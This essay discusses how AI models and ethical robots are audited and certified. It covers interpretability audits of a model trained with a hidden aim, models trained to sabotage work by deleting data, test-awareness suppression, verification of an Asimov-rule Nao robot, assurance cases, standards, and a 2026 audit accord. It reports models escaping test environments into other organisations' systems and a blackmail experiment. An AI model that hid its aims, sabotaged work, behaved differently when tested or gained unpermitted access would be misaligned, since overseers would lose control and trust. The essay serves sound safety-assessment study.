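AI companies have started to examine a model's internal activity before releasing it. To test the approach, Anthropic trained a model with a hidden aim and asked four teams of researchers to find out what was wrong with it. Three teams succeeded, using a mixture of feature analysis, behavioural tests and searches of the training data. Their success is encouraging, but it does not show how much the internal evidence contributed. Hollinsworth and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Sheshadri and colleagues in which access to internal activity did not improve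 an automated auditor's results.

Anthropic now uses these methods on its own new models. The report released with Claude Mythos Preview, called a system card, covers large-scale monitoring of internal activity during training and an analysis of the features behind destructive actions. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, an outside summary of that work, the features included "strategic manipulation" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". People chose these names, as they did for the beliefs of a Gwendolen agent. A feature that responds to descriptions of guilt does not show that the model feels guilty or that it will stop the destructive action.

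Internal activity can also help show whether recognising a test changes how a model behaves. In the system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that the model appears largely able to distinguish tests from real use internally, but that this awareness has so far had only modest effects on its behaviour. Yalvaçer, in *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card*, describes how the company investigates such effects by suppressing the internal signs that a model has recognised a test and checking whether its behaviour changes. A probe alone could not establish whether those signs affect behaviour. If a model behaved worse with them suppressed, its good test results would be a poor guide to how it would treat real users.

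To test how reliable its audits are, Anthropic trained three models to sabotage its work, for example by deleting data, and ran another blind exercise. This is a sensible way to estimate how often an audit misses a dangerous model, but three models is a very small sample. Even if an audit caught all three, the 95% upper bound on its miss rate would be about 63%, by the same reasoning that gave the 3/n rule. Anthropic also did not train these models to hide the sabotage, so they were probably easier to catch than a model that hid it.

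### Does a readable explanation have to be false?

Better techniques may not be enough if a large network is too complicated to explain. Charisi and colleagues argue that an explanation people can follow must leave out so much that it will be "a partially inaccurate simplification or a complete lie". They compare such an explanation to telling a child that babies come from a shop.

One can reply that an explanation need only be accurate about what matters to the decision. The story about the shop is a bad explanation because it is false. "Babies grow inside their mothers" is just as short and leaves out nearly all of biology, but it is true and answers the child's question.

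Researchers can check whether a short explanation is good enough by intervening on the network. Suppose a robot reports that it called the doctor because the patient's breathing had slowed. Researchers could change the network's activity to represent normal breathing and see whether the robot still calls. They could then restore the representation of slow breathing and vary other things, such as the time of day and the patient's tone of voice. If the decision depends on the patient's breathing and hardly ever on anything else, the explanation is accurate about what mattered, even if it leaves out many other features.

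But some decisions may have no short explanation. For example, a network might call the doctor when its features add up to more than 5. If the three largest contribute 1 each and 10,000 tiny ones contribute 0.0003 each, the total is 6 and the network calls. A report that listed only the three largest would account for half the total, which is too little to trigger the call. Anyone writing an accurate report would have to admit that no short list of reasons explains the call, and a hospital might reasonably refuse to use such a network for that decision.

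A small influence can also matter a lot morally. Suppose the same network subtracts 0.1 if the patient is from an ethnic minority. This would rarely change the decision, and a report listing only the three largest features would leave it out. But for a patient whose total would otherwise be 5.05, it would determine whether a doctor came. Researchers can test for this by changing only that feature in borderline cases, if someone has thought to look for it and found where the network represents it.

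## How are the methods combined to certify a machine?

Each of these methods covers only part of a machine, so people who have to approve one need to combine them. Bremner, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, describe a robot with readable ethical rules, a decision module that they partly verified by proof, and an ethical black box. They believed it was the first formally verified ethical robot, though only "in a simple laboratory test scenario".

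### One decision, from planner to record

The robot was a Nao, the same model that reminded patients to take their medicine. Its ordinary controller sets a goal, proposes tasks that might achieve it, and turns the selected task into movements. The team added an ethical layer that assesses the proposed tasks before the robot moves, and repeats the assessment about once a second.

In one trial, a second Nao stood in for a human and walked towards a dangerous object, A. The ethical robot was heading for a safe object, B. It made its decision in six steps:

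1. The controller proposed two tasks, walking to A and walking to B.
2. A simulator predicted the outcome of each. It assumed that the human would walk in a straight line to the object nearest its direction of travel, and did not know that A was dangerous. Whichever task the robot chose, the human would come within 1.5 metres of A, which the team had set as the limit for danger.
3. Because neither task kept the human safe, the ethical module called on a planner. The planner proposed three points where the robot could block the human's path: the earliest one it could reach in time and two further along.
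4. The simulator tested these points too. The human would stay far enough from A if the robot went to the first or second point, but not if it went to the third.
5. The ethical module compared all five options under a code based on Asimov's laws, which puts human safety first, then obedience, then the robot's own safety. Nobody had given the robot an order. The first and second points both brought the robot within 1.5 metres of A, but the first kept it further away, so the module chose that one.
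6. The recorder stored the positions, the options and their scores, the module's beliefs, and the rule it had applied.

The human stopped when the robot came within half a metre, and the robot then went on to B. The simulator's estimates of the walking times were wrong, so the robot approached from the side instead of waiting in the human's path. It still arrived in time because it kept updating its plan.

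Bremner and colleagues used Asimov's laws because they are simple and well known, and did not recommend them as a code of ethics. In another trial, the robot obeyed a human's order to walk to location A, even though this put it in danger. Under these laws, a passer-by could order a hospital's robot to walk down the stairs.

### What the team proved and tested

The proof is the earlier check on the Asimov governor, and it covers only the ethical module's choice between tasks. It shows that this choice respects the order of the laws. With two tasks, the model checker took less than a minute for each law.

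With three tasks, the search had not finished after a week, and the team stopped it. They then added the assumption that the comparisons were consistent, so that if task 1 beats task 2 and task 2 beats task 3, task 1 also beats task 3. Without this assumption, the tasks could beat each other in a circle, and the module would choose none of them. The check then took about three days for each law and covered 1.7 million states.

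This proof does not quite match the trial. It covers the rules the module uses when a human has given an order, but nobody gave one in the trial. The proof also covers three tasks, while the robot compared five. Bremner and colleagues consider three sufficient because the planner adds three, but the controller's original two stay on the list. The result probably extends to five, since the module compares tasks in pairs, but the checker did not establish this. The checker also examined a model that software had translated from the robot's Python program, not the program itself.

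Anyone relying on the proof should read its formulas as well. The paper defines task1 ≺ task2 to mean that task1 is better than task2, with a subscript for the respect in which it is better. It prints the property for the first law as:

□(B current_plan(task1) → ¬P(task1 ≺ task2))

Here the comparison concerns human safety, and P means that the program has calculated that comparison. Read literally, the formula forbids the robot from choosing a task that is safer for the human. This is probably a printing error, because the paper's explanation in words gives the comparison correctly and the checker would have rejected the printed version. But a regulator who received only the formula and the word "verified" could approve the wrong property.

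The team ran five kinds of trial on the physical robots and reported one representative run of each, so the results do not show how often the robot would fail. The evidence for each part of the system is uneven:

| Part of the system | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Choice between tasks | Proof for two and three tasks; physical trials with up to five |
| Simulator's predictions | Physical trials only, with some errors in timing |
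| Planner's interception points | Physical trials only, using a rule of thumb written for this experiment |
| Positions of the robots and objects | Physical trials only, using four cameras around the arena |
| Distance that counts as dangerous | None; the team chose it |
| Asimov's laws as a code of ethics | None; the team chose them as an illustration |

The distance matters because the proof takes the results of the comparisons as given. The proof would still hold if the team had set the limit at one centimetre. For the last trial, they reduced the limit to one metre and added a rule that favoured reaching the interception point early. The robot then chose the second point and got into the human's path in time, but it stopped the human much closer to A, so somebody has to decide whether a more reliable rescue is worth that extra risk.

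### Building an assurance case

An assurance case is a structured argument that makes such gaps easier to find. Engineers start with one broad claim about the system, divide it into narrower claims, and attach evidence and assumptions to each. They often draw the argument as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation, as engineers did for the pipe-inspecting underwater vehicle in *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*.

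Suppose a hospital wants to claim that its medicine robot treats patients ethically when they refuse a tablet. A short case might look like this:

| Claim | Evidence | What the evidence assumes |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The robot always follows its rules about refusals | Proof | The robot has the right facts about the patient |
| 2. The rules give the answers that patients, nurses and doctors agreed on | Scenario tests | The scenarios include the important kinds of case |
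| 3. The robot recognises refusals and signs of danger on this ward | Trials on the ward | The trials resemble ordinary shifts |
| 4. Patients and staff can find out why it acted and correct a mistake | Justifications produced by the decision process | Someone is able to complain and someone responds |
| 5. The hospital can find the cause of a failure | Records from an ethical black box | The recorder stored the relevant data |
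| **6. The agreed answers are the right way to treat these patients** | **None of the above** | **The people consulted judged well** |

None of the methods supports the last claim, because they all take the rules or the agreed answers as given. If everyone consulted thought that a robot should report every refusal to the family, the first five claims could all be true of a robot that humiliated its patients.

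The hospital can still give grounds for the last claim by stating who approved the answers, what they disagreed about, and when they will review the answers. Complaints and records may give people reasons to change their minds. These are grounds for a moral judgement, and an engineer cannot supply them by running more tests.

The third claim has some support, but weaker support than the first. Trials can only put an upper bound on the failure rate, such as the 3/n bound, and only if they resemble normal use. Simulations can add cheaper evidence. *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (Luckcuck, 2021) cites a study of 33 bugs found during a robot's field test. Researchers could reproduce all but one of them in a fairly crude simulation, but they already knew about the bugs, so the result does not show that they would have found them all by simulation alone.

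A chain of claims can also be much weaker than it looks. If the hospital is 95% confident in each of the first five claims, and they are independent, the chance that all five are true is only 0.95⁵, or about 77%. Real claims are seldom independent, and few people could justify an exact figure for each. According to *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, it is an open question how to combine results from different techniques into one defensible argument, and whether anyone can quantify the overall confidence.

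The same report warns that different techniques may not be checking the same property. In the hospital's case, the proof might treat refusal as a yes-or-no entry in the robot's memory, while the nurses running the trials count a patient turning her face away as a refusal. Both results could then be correct without supporting the same claim.

One remedy is to write down what each component assumes and guarantees. If the proof assumes that the robot always records refusals correctly, but the speech software guarantees only 98% accuracy, the engineers can see that the software doesn't meet the proof's assumption. They could then have the robot ask the patient to confirm, or weaken the claim.

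### What standards ask for

An assurance case needs agreed claims, and standards are one source of them. The British Standards Institution first published BS 8611, a guide to the ethical design and use of robots, in 2016. It applies the usual method of safety engineering to ethics, which is to identify hazards, assess the risks, and reduce them to an acceptable level.

Luckcuck explains that BS 8611 defines an ethical hazard as a potential source of ethical harm, and ethical harm as anything likely to compromise psychological, societal or environmental well-being. For the medicine robot, one hazard might be that patients feel watched, and the harm could be that they hide their symptoms. The hospital could reduce the risk by telling them exactly what the robot reports. Including this analysis in the assurance case would be useful because testing the robot's decisions would not reveal that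 patients had stopped confiding in anyone. But BS 8611 only gives guidance, so following it does not certify a robot, and people still have to decide how much ethical risk is acceptable.

IEEE 7001, a standard from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, covers only transparency. Its aim is to set "measurable, testable levels of transparency", in the words of a summary quoted by Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems*. It has separate scales for five groups: users, the general public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses. Each scale runs from 0, for no transparency, to 5. For users, the levels are roughly:

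| Level | What the user gets |
|---|---|
| 1 | Information about how the system works, with examples of what it will do |
| 2 | The same information as interactive training |
| 3 | A brief explanation, on request, of what the system has just done |
| 4 | A brief explanation, on request, of what it would do in a given situation |
| 5 | A continuous explanation that adapts to the user |

Levels 3 and 4 resemble the "Why did you do that?" button and the hypothetical questions that Charisi and colleagues proposed for care robots. A machine can have a different level for each group, so the medicine robot might need only level 3 for patients but a higher level for investigators, who need detailed records.

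These levels are much easier to check than a general demand for openness. Fisher and colleagues conclude that nobody could certify a system against an IEEE recommendation that autonomous systems should have "a high level of transparency". However, IEEE 7001 does not measure whether the machine's decisions are good. A robot that ignored patients who complained too often could score well if it explained this clearly.

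### Proposals for certification

Fisher and colleagues describe certification as an independent body's decision that a system complies with the regulations. Current methods generally assume that engineers can list every hazard in advance and that the list will not change during the machine's life. A home care robot may meet hazards that nobody listed, and if it learns, it may create new ones.

Fisher and colleagues propose dividing a machine's behaviour into three layers. Their examples come from aviation:

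- **Reactions** are automatic responses to the surroundings, such as those of an autopilot.
- **Rules** cover normal operation, as the Rules of the Air do.
- **Principles** cover situations for which there is no suitable rule, or in which it may be right to break one. In a pilot, this is called airmanship.

A certifier could then ask for different evidence about each layer. For the medicine robot, engineers could test whether it avoids bumping into beds and prove that it follows the hospital's rule about reporting refusals. The third layer is the hardest to certify because the regulator must say beforehand whether, for example, the robot may enter a room it has been told not to enter if the patient inside collapses.

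Fisher and colleagues suggest deciding what to require of a machine by looking at how people qualify for the same job. This is a sensible start, but licensing tests leave out a lot that examiners can take for granted in a person. For example, a nursing exam doesn't need to cover whether to step over an unconscious visitor to deliver a tablet on time, but a regulator would have to write such things down for a robot.

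The requirements must also specify how much useful work the machine has to do. Fisher and colleagues point out that an automated air traffic controller could prevent every collision by grounding all aircraft. Similarly, a care robot could avoid overriding a patient's wishes by never calling a doctor.

No body appears to certify ethical behaviour itself. The IEEE's CertifAIEd programme comes closest, but it assesses transparency, accountability, bias and privacy. Companies can also be certified under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages its AI. Neither certificate means that a machine will make the right choice when a patient refuses her medicine. Fisher and colleagues leave the question of what makes a decision good outside the scope of their proposal.

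### Outside audits of AI companies

For a general-purpose language model, the nearest equivalent to an assurance case is the developer's system card. Besides the analysis of internal activity described in the last section, it may report tests of dangerous abilities, deception and behaviour under pressure. These results resemble the evidence in an assurance case, but the developer chooses the tests, and readers often have to work out which claims the results support and what assumptions those claims depend on. A hospital can also limit its claim to one robot on one ward, whereas a general-purpose model may write a eulogy for one person and advise another on whether to leave her husband.

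Outside auditors could make this evidence more credible. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, distinguishes two kinds of assessment. One confirms a developer's work, for example by repeating its tests or reviewing its methods, and the other tests the developer's safety claims by different methods. An auditor of moral judgement who only repeated the developer's questionnaire could miss a model that answers well but acts badly, as in the blackmail experiment.

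In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with the White House that includes outside audits. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

1. Internal controls monitor each model's capabilities and alignment during training and use. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should ensure that models do not hack or gain access to systems in unintended ways.
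2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and oversees the rest.

So the auditors' main task is to examine the companies' controls. A later White House statement, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, describes the auditor's job more broadly as "to monitor model safety". Neither description covers how much access the auditors will get, whether they will run their own tests, or whether they will publish their findings.

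The emphasis on unintended access follows several incidents. Mascellino reports that Anthropic had disclosed four cases in which its models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without permission. He also reports that Meta and OpenAI had disclosed incidents. An auditor can examine controls against unintended access fairly objectively, because there is usually a record of who had permission to use a system.

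It is less clear what an auditor would do about ethics more generally. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the aim was to give people confidence that the technology "works in the way that we intend", according to The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026). An audit with that aim checks the technology against the company's own intentions. If a company intended its model to keep lonely users talking for as long as possible, an audit could confirm that the model did so reliably. The published terms don't require the auditor to judge whether that intention is right, so that step is unsupported, as it was in the hospital's case.

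The auditors may start work before they have standards to audit against, because the companies agreed to hire them by 31 December 2026 but do not have to have minimum standards for their controls in place until 31 January 2027. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* compares such auditors to financial accounting firms. Accountants, however, work to detailed standards that their clients did not write. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes AI Assurance Levels, which would standardise what different audits can conclude. It also recommends credible oversight of the auditors and audits that cover the whole organisation, including how it makes safety decisions and uses its models internally. Desai (2026),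 in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors. Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI assurance services and so has a commercial interest in the answer, but the question is fair when each company chooses and pays its own auditor.
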